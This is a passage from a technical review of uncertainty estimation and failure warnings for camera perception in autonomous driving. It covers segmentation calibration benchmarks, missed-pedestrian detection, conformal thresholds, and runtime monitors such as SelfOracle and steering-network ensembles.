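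An uncertainty score with an AUROC of 0.86 can also fail to detect dangerous errors. Segmentation networks make many of their errors along the edges of objects, where uncertainty is usually high even in clear weather. Suppose 80% of the wrong pixels lie along edges, and each of these has a 95% chance of being more uncertain than a random correct pixel. The other 20% belong to pedestrians that the network labels as road, and for these the chance is 50%. The AUROC is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86, even though uncertainty is no better than chance at detecting the missed pedestrians.

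### The BRAVO challenge

*The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly 100 submissions to a common test. The test included ACDC images, photographs with objects rarely seen on roads, and Cityscapes images with artificial raindrops, lens flare, inserted objects or replaced backgrounds. One track limited training to Cityscapes, and the other allowed up to six more datasets, including BDD100K and the Indian images.

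The organisers calculated a semantic score, which combines mIoU with five measures of confidence, including ECE and the AUROC for finding wrong pixels, and a second score for how well low confidence identifies objects of unknown classes. Across the submissions, the two scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so a developer who picks a method because it detects unknown objects cannot assume that it also finds errors on familiar ones. Results under real fog, rain and snow were closely correlated (0.92 to 0.97). Results at night correlated less with those in the other three conditions (0.72 to 0.80), and least with those on the photographs with rare objects (0.37).

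Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024) won with a simple method, described in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*. They added a single linear layer to the general-purpose model DINOv2 and trained the whole model on Cityscapes. The table shows some of the figures they list, averaged over all test sets except the one with rare objects. The last column is the share of wrong pixels that a system would still accept with its threshold set to accept 95% of the correct ones.

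| Network | mIoU (%) | ECE (%) | AUROC | Wrong pixels accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 large, linear layer (winner) | 76.7 | 2.0 | 0.914 | 38.8 |
| DINOv2 giant, Mask2Former decoder | 78.2 | 5.0 | 0.879 | 63.6 |
| DeiT III small, linear layer | 44.9 | 1.7 | 0.892 | 54.2 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 73.9 | 52.7 | 0.925 | 34.7 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 67.4 | 30.7 | 0.772 | 71.9 |

High calibration error under shift is evidently avoidable. The winner's ECE was 2.0%, whereas de Jorge and colleagues found values of around 20% on ACDC. These results are only loosely comparable, because four of the five test sets in the winner's average are edited Cityscapes images. But SegFormer-B5 had an ECE of 30.7% on the same images, so the test was not easy in general.

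DINOv2's huge training set probably doesn't explain the good calibration, because DeiT III, a small model trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, had a slightly lower ECE than the winner despite having by far the lowest mIoU in the table. Kerssies and colleagues say they don't know why their ECE values are so low. Their well-calibrated networks all use a plain linear layer. Replacing it with the more elaborate Mask2Former decoder raised mIoU but made every measure of confidence worse, which is consistent with Mask2Former's poor PRR on ACDC in the earlier study.

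The ensemble combined good ranking with very poor calibration. Its confidence was off by more than 50 points, but it accepted the smallest share of wrong pixels in the table. An engineer can correct for this by choosing a threshold on test images. SegFormer's problem is harder to fix, because many of its wrong pixels have higher confidence than its correct ones. Even the ensemble accepted about a third of all wrong pixels, so at this threshold none of the networks could serve as the only safeguard.

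Training on more datasets did not help. The best entry trained on several datasets scored 62.6 in the overall ranking, against 77.9 for the winner trained on Cityscapes alone. The teams and models differed between tracks, which weakens the comparison, but the two methods that appeared in both tracks showed no notable gain either. By contrast, Williams and colleagues found in Scotland that varied training data from BDD100K greatly improved error detection.

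### Networks trained on their own labels

Semi-supervised training reduces labelling costs by having a network learn partly from labels it generates itself. UniMatchV2, a leading method, has the network label a slightly altered version of an unlabelled image, then trains it to give the same labels to heavily altered versions. *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (Landgraf, Hillemann and Ulrich, 2025) compares UniMatchV2 with ordinary training on the labelled images alone. Both networks used DINOv2 and had labels for one eighth of the Cityscapes training images.

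UniMatchV2 was more accurate than ordinary training on Cityscapes, with an mIoU of 84.0% against 82.9%, and stayed ahead in simulated fog and rain. To test whether uncertainty finds errors, Landgraf and colleagues call a pixel uncertain if its entropy is above the median for its image, and measure the share of wrong pixels that are uncertain. On Cityscapes, this share was 83.5% with ordinary training but 58.6% with UniMatchV2. In fog and rain, it was about 85% against just over 60%. Half of all pixels are uncertain by definition, so flagging pixels at random would catch 50% of errors, and UniMatchV2's uncertainty did only a little better. In one foggy street, both networks misclassified part of the scene as a building, and only the ordinary one was uncertain about it.

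A likely cause is that UniMatchV2 trains the network to repeat its own predictions under difficult conditions, even when those predictions are wrong. Williams and colleagues avoided this with their unlabelled local images by excluding uncertain pixels from the matching.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the published figures are hard to reconcile. UniMatchV2 was wrong on 12.7% of the half of pixels it was certain about, or 6.4% of all pixels. If these make up 41.4% of its errors, about 15% of all pixels were wrong. By comparison, Cygert and colleagues' network mislabelled 4.5% of Cityscapes pixels, even though its mIoU was only 74.1%. The UniMatchV2 figures may count as errors the pixels that Cityscapes leaves unlabelled, such as the bonnet of the recording car. If so, the measure would partly reflect how certain a network is about the bonnet, and the gap between the two kinds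 of training could be smaller for real mistakes.

### Results with models from 2026

Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026) used the same measure in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* to test four uncertainty methods on the smallest version of SAM2, Meta's general-purpose segmentation model. They trained it further on Cityscapes and tested it in the heaviest simulated fog and rain. The two methods not yet described are test-time augmentation, which averages the predictions for flipped and resized copies of the image, and evidential learning, which trains the network to output an amount of evidence for each class. In evidential learning, little total evidence means high uncertainty. "Flagged" is the share of wrong pixels with above-median entropy.

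| Method | Fog: mIoU | ECE | Flagged | Rain: mIoU | ECE | Flagged | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | 54.0 | 3.1 | 80.1 | 46.7 | 5.1 | 80.9 | 59 |
| Test-time augmentation | 56.5 | 7.5 | 77.4 | 49.0 | 0.8 | 83.9 | 203 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 54.5 | 5.7 | 81.4 | 49.4 | 5.3 | 78.3 | 656 |
| Sub-ensemble | 51.1 | 4.8 | 89.5 | 45.7 | 7.1 | 83.2 | 315 |
| Evidential learning | 51.0 | 14.3 | 67.1 | 40.9 | 12.2 | 75.1 | 73 |

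In clear weather, the single prediction had an mIoU of 76.6% and an ECE of 0.95%. Both got much worse in fog and rain, so the older finding that calibration suffers under shift still holds for this model. ECE rose much less than it did on ACDC in 2023, but simulated weather keeps the camera and the streets the same, so this doesn't prove that newer models are better calibrated in real weather.

The finding that plain softmax scores are hard to beat also holds up fairly well. Test-time augmentation had the lowest ECE in rain, but in fog its ECE was more than twice that of the single prediction, so a developer could not rely on it without knowing the weather in advance. Dropout took 11 times as long as a single prediction and flagged fewer errors in rain. Only the sub-ensemble flagged more errors in both conditions, but it had lower accuracy, worse calibration and five times the computing time.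 Landgraf and colleagues conclude that no method is best overall.

A cheaper way to improve on confidence is to look at a pixel's surroundings. Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Prism*, use an image generator to paint the street in one colour per class, then a small second module to correct the result. Their error score is a weighted sum of three parts:

- the uncertainty of the pixel (1 minus its confidence), with a weight of 1
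- the average uncertainty in the surrounding 5 × 5 pixels, with a weight of 0.5
- the disagreement between the painted and the corrected version, with a weight of 0.2

The parts are put on a common scale using the training images before they are added together. Computing the score requires no further pass through the network and does not change the labels.

The network was trained on Cityscapes and tested on ACDC's real bad-weather images without adaptation. Each score was graded by the area under the precision-recall curve for wrong pixels, which is high if most of the flagged pixels are wrong and most of the wrong pixels are flagged. Plain confidence reached 0.658 and the combined score 0.756. Both scores rank the same predictions, so the gain comes entirely from separating wrong pixels from correct ones more accurately. Few other improvements over plain confidence have been shown on real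 fog, rain, snow and night images without using any of those images in training.

This measure is not comparable between datasets, however, because random uncertainty scores would get a value equal to the share of wrong pixels. SegFormer-B0 scored only 0.442 on Cityscapes with plain confidence, mainly because errors are rare there. The same effect probably explains why Kerssies and colleagues found that more accurate networks scored lower on this measure. By AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common errors are, their large DINOv2 network was slightly better at finding its errors than the far less accurate DeiT III.

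Cai and colleagues' network has an mIoU of only 46.9% on ACDC, about the same as the old ResNet-50 and far below the 77% or more that the best networks reach without training on ACDC's bad-weather images. A stronger network already avoids many of the easier errors, and Cai and colleagues' experiments don't show whether neighbouring pixels and a second opinion help as much with the errors that remain.

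## Can an object detector warn of road users it fails to see?

A segmentation network gives every pixel a label and a confidence value. If it mistakes a pedestrian for road, those pixels still have confidence values, which may be low. But if an object detector misses a pedestrian in the dark, it produces no box for them and so no confidence value to check, and its output can look the same as for an empty pavement.

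### How a detector loses a pedestrian

Most detectors propose many more boxes than there are objects. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, makes up to 1,000 predictions per image. The software then discards boxes below the confidence threshold and, where several boxes overlap, keeps only the most confident one. A missed pedestrian may therefore have had a low-confidence box that the software discarded, or no box at all.

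DETR always outputs 100 boxes and can label any of them as background. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*, Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2024) show a giraffe behind a fence that DETR missed because it rated background as slightly more probable than giraffe. The most probable class alone doesn't show how close DETR came to detecting the animal, so they want researchers to assess all the class probabilities.

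Other objects have no matching box, even at very low confidence. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal ran a large detector, YOLOv8x, on driving images for *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* and kept every box with a confidence of at least 0.001, but 11% to 18% of the objects still had no match. A score computed from the boxes can warn of these objects only indirectly, for example if the detector also becomes less certain about the objects it does detect.

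Average uncertainty over the accepted boxes is a poor way to detect this. Suppose a detector accepts boxes with confidence of at least 0.5, and fog reduces its confidence as follows.

| Road user | Confidence in clear air | Confidence in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Near car | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Near van | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Cyclist | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Distant pedestrian | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| More distant pedestrian | 0.55 | 0.20 |

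In clear air, the average uncertainty (1 minus confidence) of the five boxes is 0.24. In fog, the detector loses both pedestrians, and the average for the remaining three boxes falls to 0.18, even though every confidence value has dropped. This could easily happen on real roads, because fog hides distant objects first, and those tend to have low confidence even in clear air. Counting the two discarded boxes would raise the average to 0.41, but this only works if the detector still produces a box for the object it misses.

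A stricter uncertainty threshold makes a detector miss more road users. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024) points out that correct and wrong boxes overlap in their uncertainty, so a system that removes uncertain boxes also removes some correct ones.

Running several detectors helps if at least one of them detects the object. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US standards agency NIST, tested five detectors on a stop sign, mostly in the CARLA simulator. It recorded each detector's confidence that the sign was there, counted anything below 0.20 as zero, and calculated the mean and standard deviation. Fog and a low sun impaired the detectors most, and the effect grew with distance.

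If three detectors report 0.9 and two miss the sign, the standard deviation is 0.44, a clear warning. If all five miss it, the standard deviation is zero, the same as when all five report 0.9. The mean differs between these two cases, but a mean of zero reveals a miss only because the researchers know there is a sign to find. On an unknown road, five detectors that all report nothing may be viewing an empty street. Shared misses are also quite likely here, since all five detectors were trained on the same collection of everyday photographs, COCO.

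### Rejecting whole images

Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) propose in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* that a detector should be able to refuse an entire image. For driving, they trained two detectors, Faster R-CNN and ATSS, to find pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles in street photographs from nuImages. The main test set was 45,000 images from BDD100K, which come from different cities and cameras and include night and bad weather. They also made damaged copies with artificial fog, snow, blur, noise and similar effects at three strengths.

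To test rejection, they added 110,000 images of house numbers, animals and household objects, none containing road users. They combined the uncertainties of up to 100 boxes per image in several ways and calculated the AUROC for separating these images from the BDD100K street images.

| Image score | Faster R-CNN | ATSS |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over all boxes | 0.271 | 0.188 |
| Average over all boxes | 0.841 | 0.922 |
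| Average over the three most certain boxes | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Most certain box only | 0.960 | 0.957 |

Most of the 100 boxes are noise, so averaging over all of them hides the few that matter. The sum does far worse than chance, probably because a busy street produces more boxes than a picture of a house number.

The high AUROC of the three-box average doesn't show that it can warn of missed pedestrians. An image without road users should have no confident boxes, so this test mainly measures how well the detector recognizes images that contain none of the objects it was trained to find. An empty country road might get a high uncertainty although the detector has missed nothing, while a night street with three well-lit cars gets a low one no matter how many pedestrians the detector has missed.

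The damaged images are a more relevant test. Oksuz and colleagues grouped images by uncertainty and found that average precision fell steadily from the most certain group to the least certain. Missed objects lower average precision, so this is evidence that the uncertainty score tracks real failures. But the groups mix clean and badly damaged images, so the link between uncertainty and precision may come only from how badly the images are damaged, as it did in Bär and colleagues' tests.

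Choosing a rejection threshold normally requires examples of images to reject. Oksuz and colleagues made these examples by blacking out the labelled road users in nuImages validation images. With the resulting threshold, Faster R-CNN accepted 94% of the BDD100K images and rejected 88% of those without road users.

### Good calibration despite missed objects

They also wanted a box's confidence to reflect both its class and its position. Their localisation-aware calibration error works like ECE, except that it treats each class separately and compares the average confidence in each bin with

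precision × average intersection over union of the correct boxes

If 90% of the boxes in a bin are correct and these overlap the true boxes by 0.8 on average, the confidence should be 0.72. On BDD100K, Faster R-CNN was overconfident, with a calibration error of 26.5%. A linear correction fitted on nuImages reduced this to 9.8%. For ATSS, which was underconfident, the error fell from 16.8% to 9.0%. The combined measure of detection errors did not change for either detector, because the correction changes confidence scores without adding boxes.

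The table shows results, in percent, for the corrected detectors with image rejection switched on. A box needed an overlap of only 0.1 with the true box to count as correct, so badly placed boxes alone do not explain the missed objects.

| Detector and images | Calibration error | Wrong boxes among those accepted | Objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 9.5 | 13.2 | 58.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, damaged BDD100K | 7.2 | 12.2 | 74.7 |
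| ATSS, BDD100K | 8.8 | 14.2 | 55.7 |
| ATSS, damaged BDD100K | 6.8 | 14.3 | 72.5 |

Damaging the images raises the share of objects each detector misses by about 17 percentage points, while calibration improves and the share of wrong boxes hardly changes. An engineer who saw only the accepted boxes would find no sign of these extra misses. Objects in rejected images count as missed, but Faster R-CNN rejected only about 6% of the undamaged images, so rejection explains few of its misses on them.

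*On Calibration of Object Detectors*, by Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, reports a similar result in simulated fog. According to the summary in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a correction fitted after training cut the calibration error on Foggy Cityscapes from 18.5% to 10.0%, but the fog still made the detector less accurate.

Besides class probabilities, probabilistic detectors estimate uncertainty about each box by outputting a variance for each of the four numbers that define it. A blurred edge should give a larger variance. Oksuz and colleagues tested two such versions of Faster R-CNN on everyday photographs. For recognising images without familiar objects, the box variances gave AUROCs of 0.876 and 0.850, while class confidence alone gave 0.941 in both versions. Combining class and box uncertainty gave 0.932, so the variances did not help.

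They suggest that class confidence does better because the classifier also trains on many regions without objects, which keeps it from being confident everywhere. The test did not include fog or night streets, where blurred edges could make the variances more useful. Vassilev and colleagues planned to test a probabilistic detector, Gaussian YOLOv3, in simulated weather, but left it out because it no longer matched current detectors. In any weather, a detector gives variances only for the boxes it draws, not for the road users it misses.

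### Setting a budget for missed objects

Oksuz and colleagues chose their confidence thresholds on nuImages to balance wrong boxes against missed objects. On BDD100K, Faster R-CNN then missed 58% of the objects while only 13% of its boxes were wrong, so the thresholds were too strict for the new images. A lower threshold would recover some of the missed objects, and conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing how low to set it.

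The developer first chooses a budget α, the largest acceptable share of missed objects, and collects n labelled calibration images. For each image i and each possible threshold τ, the loss L_i(τ) is the share of its objects that have no matching box with a confidence of at least τ. If R(τ) is the average loss over the n images, the method picks the highest threshold for which

n/(n + 1) · R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

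The term 1/(n + 1) covers the worst case for the next image, in which the detector misses every object. Suppose there are 99 calibration images and the budget is 20%.

| Threshold τ | Average share missed, R(τ) | Left side of the formula | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 31.0% | 0.317 | No |
| 0.30 | 22.0% | 0.228 | No |
| 0.20 | 19.5% | 0.203 | No |
| 0.15 | 18.0% | 0.188 | Yes |

The method chooses 0.15 from these four thresholds. A threshold of 0.20 keeps the average below 20% on the calibration images, but leaves too little margin for the next image. With only nine calibration images, the average would have to be 11.1% or less.

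This guarantees that the expected share of missed objects in a new image is at most 20%, provided that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable. Images are exchangeable if every order of them is equally probable, so the new image is no more likely to be a hard one than any of the others. The condition holds for images drawn at random from the same pool, but it fails for a night image if all the calibration images show clear days.

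Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only on average, so some images can exceed the budget by a wide margin if others stay below it. The loss also counts every object equally, so a detector that finds all the vehicles and misses every pedestrian stays within a 20% budget if pedestrians make up less than a fifth of the objects in each image.

### The price of the budget at night

Taylor and colleagues applied this method to YOLOv8x without retraining the detector. They used BDD100K and DAWN, a small set of real traffic images taken in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. The budget was 20% in each case. False alarms here mean false positives.

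| Test images | Threshold set on | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | All four conditions together | 25.1% | Not given |
| DAWN, each condition | The same condition | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | Clear days | 28–36% | Not given |
| BDD100K, night | The same condition | Within the budget | 43–117 |

The threshold from clear days fails at night, as expected when the images are not exchangeable. In fog, the shared DAWN threshold exceeded the budget in 98% of 200 random splits into calibration and test images. Calibrating separately for each condition solves both problems, but at night it produces 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The BDD100K images in Oksuz and colleagues' test contain about 12 road users each, so this would mean roughly four to ten false alarms for every real road user, more than a car could brake for.

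This trade-off arises partly because some objects never get a box. If 18% of objects have no matching box at any threshold, a 20% budget for missed objects leaves only two percentage points for objects that do have one. The system then has to accept nearly every box, however low its score. That detector could not meet a budget below 18% in those conditions.

The car also has to identify the condition it is driving in. A clock can identify night, but the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried did not isolate fog. Keser and colleagues' novelty scores detected most of ACDC's foggy images, but that test only required separating fog from clear weather. Here the estimator would also have to distinguish fog from rain, snow and sand, and misidentifying the condition would select a threshold without a valid guarantee.

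Weather also changes within a drive and persists for minutes at a time, so a car's next camera images are not random draws from a varied pool. Weighting the calibration images by their similarity to the current one can help. But the correction for the remaining mismatch depends on how far the distribution of calibration images is from that of the images encountered on the road, which developers don't know in practice.

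### Choosing the number of false alarms

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* also proposes to make the price a choice. The developer decides how many false alarms, λ, are worth accepting to avoid one missed object. If a box has probability p of being a real object, keeping it costs 1 − p false alarms on average and dropping it costs λp. The system should therefore keep the box when

p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

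With λ = 10, the system keeps every box that has at least a 9.1% chance of being real. Taylor and colleagues estimate p with a separate model that uses the box's confidence, size and position, its overlap with other boxes, and further outputs of the detector. They fitted this model on 21,831 labelled BDD100K images. On other BDD100K images, the estimated probabilities differed from the actual share of real objects by an average of only 0.11 percentage points. But in DAWN's fog, 17% of the boxes with estimates near the 9.1% cut-off were real, so the system would discard some boxes in fog that it should keep.

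They also tested whether information about the whole image could help choose a better threshold. Thresholds based on the pixels, the pattern of confidence values or the detector's image features all failed tests with criteria they had fixed in advance. Separate thresholds for each weather condition did not reduce the combined penalty for misses and false alarms either. It stayed between 0.98 and 1.03 times the penalty with a single threshold. Choosing the best threshold for each image in hindsight would lower the penalty, but they attribute 87% to 91% of that reduction on BDD100K to chance.

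These results count against adjusting the threshold to how unfamiliar an image looks, as Kees and colleagues did. Taylor and colleagues found useful information in the individual boxes instead, though the gain was small. Adding more of the detector's outputs to the model lowered the cost by 2.8% on BDD100K and hardly at all on DAWN.

The probabilities can also provide a running estimate of errors without any labels. Adding up 1 − p over the accepted boxes gives the expected number of false alarms in an image. Adding up p over the discarded boxes would similarly estimate how many real objects the system has missed by discarding their boxes. For example, 40 discarded boxes with a probability of 5% each would mean about two missed objects. This estimate would warn directly of missed road users, but it would leave out objects that never had a box, and it would probably be too low in fog.

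### Estimating accuracy in new conditions without labels

A manufacturer may also want to know how accurate a detector is in a new town or season before anyone labels the images. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) proposed estimating the accuracy of image classifiers from how much a new set of images differs from the training set. For detectors, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments*, measure how much the boxes move when they disturb the detector:

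1. Run the detector normally on every image in the new set.
2. Run it again with Monte Carlo dropout.
3. Pair the boxes from the two runs and measure how well each pair overlaps.
4. Average the result over all images, and convert it to an estimate of mean average precision with a straight line fitted on labelled datasets.

They tested this with a detector trained on COCO, using ten datasets with vehicles, including BDD100K, and nine with pedestrians. For each dataset, they fitted the line on altered versions of the others and then estimated the detector's accuracy on that dataset. The table gives the average error of these estimates in percentage points. Its last row, calculated from their published accuracies, gives the error from guessing the average accuracy on the other datasets.

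| Estimate based on | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Box stability | 2.25 | 3.29 |
| Share of boxes above a learned confidence level | 4.46 | 4.13 |
| Entropy | 5.52 | 3.42 |
| Distance between training and test features | 7.02 | 3.76 |
| Average accuracy on the other datasets | 4.99 | 5.84 |

For vehicles, feature distance, which measures how unfamiliar a dataset looks, estimated accuracy less well than the simple guess. Box stability did much better, with an error of only 1.9 points on BDD100K. For pedestrians, box stability was barely better than entropy or feature distance. On CityPersons, its error was 6.3 points when the true accuracy was 11.8%.

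Box stability can also miss objects that the detector fails to see. An object missed in both runs has no boxes to compare, and a box that disappears in one run may be left out of the average, which covers only paired boxes. The method can still predict accuracy indirectly if difficult conditions make the remaining boxes unstable.

Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, estimate a detector's accuracy using the overlapping boxes it normally discards, so they need to run it only once. They argue that a difference in features is not enough to predict accuracy, because it doesn't capture object size, clutter or objects hidden behind others. Their estimate combines two measurements. The first is how closely the discarded boxes around a low-confidence detection line up. If they lie in nearly the same place,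 it tends to mean that the detector is repeatedly placing boxes where there is no real object. The second is how much of the support from all the boxes belongs to high-confidence detections. A large share tends to mean that the detector has found real objects.

They tested the method on images with artificial damage of varying strength, which produced a wider range of accuracies than the altered images in the earlier work. They reported better estimates than box stability gave. The discarded boxes provide some evidence about objects the detector almost found. But both methods average over a whole set of images (up to 5,000 in Yang and colleagues' tests), so they can help a manufacturer decide whether a detector is ready for a new city, but they can't warn a driver about a particular street.

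## Do warnings come in time to prevent driving failures?

Accuracy on labelled images shows only indirectly how dangerous fog or darkness is. A car can misread hundreds of pixels without harm if it stays in its lane and stops for obstacles, but a single mistake at the wrong moment can cause a crash. Closed-loop tests, in which the software steers a simulated car and its steering determines what the camera shows next, measure the danger more directly. A small error can grow in these tests, because a car that drifts towards the verge gets a view that was rare in the software's training images. Researchers can also measure how many seconds pass between an alarm and a failure.

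### How changed conditions affect driving

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, trained networks that turn a camera image directly into steering and throttle commands. They tested the networks in VISTA, a simulator that rebuilds scenes from recordings of real drives, and changed up to three of five factors: city or country, season, weather, time of day, and whether the road users were cars or animals. A run succeeds if it lasts 200 steps (just under seven seconds at 30 steps a second) without an event that ends it early.

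They report how far each network's result fell from its result in the conditions it had trained on. On average, results fell by 6.9% when dry weather changed to rain, 31.0% from day to night, and 31.2% from country to city. The drop from night to day was 67.4%, but they describe no network trained only at night, so the basis of that figure is unclear. These percentages are not crash rates per mile, and a 6.9% loss in seven-second runs would be very large on a real road.

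The networks behind these averages also differed widely. A transformer trained from scratch succeeded in 57.2% of runs in changed conditions, and a convolutional network in 40.4%. With image features from the general-purpose model CLIP, the success rate rose to 86.4%. Features from BLIP-2, another general-purpose model, gave 88.5%, but each decision took 2.4 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 32 metres.

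The BLIP-2 results are also relevant to novelty scores. The table shows success rates for a network trained only on dry summer days in the countryside.

| Test condition | Factors changed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Country, summer, dry, day | 0 | 100% |
| The same at night | 1 | 92.1% |
| City by day | 1 | 60.6% |
| City at night | 2 | 84.8% |
| City in rain | 2 | 80.7% |
| Country, winter, snow | 2 | 99.1% |

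The network drove almost perfectly on snowy country roads, even though snow changes their appearance a great deal. It did worst in the city on a dry day, and better there in darkness or rain. A warning score that rose with each change from the training conditions would therefore be higher for the city at night than by day, even though the network drove worse by day. The recorded streets may differ between conditions, so these results don't prove that darkness made the city easier. Mallak and Maalouf did not test a warning score.

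### SelfOracle

An early attempt to predict failures during a drive is SelfOracle, which Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built around an autoencoder's reconstruction error. It works as follows:

1. Train an autoencoder on images from sunny drives, the same conditions in which the steering network learned to drive.
2. Record the reconstruction errors on those images and fit a gamma distribution to them. This is a skewed bell curve for values that can't be negative.
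3. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate ε, and set the threshold at the error that the fitted curve exceeds with probability ε.
4. While the car drives, average the errors of the last few images and raise the alarm when the average passes the threshold.

In one example, the fitted curve has a shape parameter of 15 and a rate parameter of 392, so its mean is 15/392, or 0.038. This curve gives a threshold of 0.056 for a false alarm rate of 5% and 0.065 for 1%. Averaging over several images keeps one odd image from setting off the alarm, but it also delays the alarm when conditions worsen suddenly.

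Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle with three steering networks on three tracks in Udacity's simulator. The cars drove at up to 30 mph in sunshine, rain, snow, fog and a day-night cycle, and in each kind of bad weather combined with that cycle. The intensity rose and fell over 60 seconds. The cars crashed or left the road 765 times in 72 drives, and 526 of these failures came after enough undisturbed driving to count.

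An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it came in a stretch of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the failure. The rival method, DeepRoad, measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. Its developers had not released their code, so Stocco and Calzana wrote their own version. The false alarm rates in the table are the share of three-second stretches with an alarm, among those that did not lead to a failure.

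| Monitor and intended false alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms in sunshine | False alarms in changed conditions | Alarms followed by a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| SelfOracle, 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |
| DeepRoad, 5% | 33% | 5.4% | 9.7% | 12% |
| DeepRoad, 1% | 21% | 4.0% | 6.3% | 11% |

SelfOracle was clearly better than this version of DeepRoad. The paper's introduction says SelfOracle predicted 77% of failures with a false alarm rate of 1%, but the detailed results show that it predicted 56% at the 1% setting and 77% only at the 5% setting.

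At 30 mph, a car travels about 54 metres in four seconds. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it stops in 2.7 seconds and 18 metres, so these warnings came early enough. At 110 km/h, the same braking takes 6.1 seconds and 93 metres, and stopping takes even longer if a human driver has to take over first.

SelfOracle predicted failures almost as well six seconds ahead as it did closer to them, although Stocco and Calzana had expected prediction to get harder further ahead. They suggest that the tracks were already full of unusual weather, so SelfOracle's score was high long before the car got into trouble. If so, SelfOracle mostly detected the weather. A weather alarm can still come in time, because heavy rain usually starts well before the crash it causes. But it also goes off when the car is not about to leave the road, which fits the finding that about seven in ten alarms were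 not followed by a failure.

### Disagreement between steering networks

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared SelfOracle with Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles on 265 failures in the same simulator. A steering network outputs an angle instead of class probabilities, so the uncertainty score for dropout and ensembles is the variance of the predicted angles. For example, the variance is zero if five networks all steer 2 degrees to the left, but high if two of them steer to the right instead. The comparison also included ThirdEye, which computes its score from a map of the image regions that influenced the steering.

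The failures came from three sets of drives. The first had severe weather and changes between day and night, and the second had milder rain, fog and snow. The third had sunny weather but a faulty driving network, for example because of inadequate training. Grewal and colleagues checked for alarms one, two and three seconds before each failure. Each cell gives the percentage of failures predicted, then the percentage of alarms that were correct, both averaged over the three times.

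| Monitor | Severe weather and night | Milder weather | Faulty network, sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 / 100 | 90 / 91 | 93 / 98 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100 / 42 | 89 / 91 | 92 / 100 |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 96 / 22 | 83 / 26 | 95 / 63 |
| SelfOracle | 95 / 72 | 84 / 44 | 57 / 65 |
| ThirdEye | 94 / 19 | 75 / 12 | 95 / 43 |

SelfOracle predicted nearly all failures in severe weather but only slightly more than half of those caused by a faulty network. A novelty score would be expected to miss many of these failures, since a sunny road looks familiar even when the network steers badly. The share it predicted rose from 41% three seconds ahead to 82% one second ahead, presumably because a car already leaving its lane has an unusual view of the road.

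The ensembles did well on all three sets and needed little computing time. Five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle. However, these steering networks are only about 4.7 megabytes each, and an ensemble of segmentation networks takes far longer.

The evaluation makes the ensembles look better than they would be in a car. Grewal and colleagues tried five thresholds for each method and reported the best result, which can be identified only after the failures are known. Their overall score, F3, also gives much more weight to the share of failures predicted than to the share of alarms that are correct. In severe weather, the ensemble of five scored 87% even though 58% of its alarms were false.

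It is also unclear which drives the false alarms came from, because the paper gives sunny drives in one place and the abnormal conditions in another. If they came from sunny drives, 100% correct alarms in severe weather would show only that the ensemble never raised an alarm in sunshine. It could still have raised one on every stretch of rainy road, dangerous or not.

Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for the ensembles and applied them to recorded drives from earlier work, so the ensembles seem to have processed images from drives that other networks had steered. For the faulty networks, this is closer to a separate check of the road images than to a measure of the driving network's own uncertainty. A car could use such a check, but the result doesn't show that a faulty network can detect its own uncertainty.

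In milder weather, the warnings also tended to come late. One second before a failure, the ensemble of 50 had detected every case and SelfOracle 98%, but three seconds before, they had detected only 70% and 62%. A car travelling at 30 mph cannot stop in one second, but Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work that found three seconds enough to avoid a failure at that speed.

### How many false alarms a driver would get

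A monitor that checks 10 images a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. With a false alarm rate of 1% per image, it would give the driver 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds.

Neighbouring images are similar, so false alarms tend to come in runs. If an average run lasts 30 images, the 360 falsely flagged images form only 12 alarms. Requiring several unusual images in a row before raising an alarm removes short runs but not long ones. Three false alarms in a row would occur by chance once in a million tries if they were independent, but when a low sun dazzles the camera for a minute, the rule only delays the alarm by a fraction of a second.

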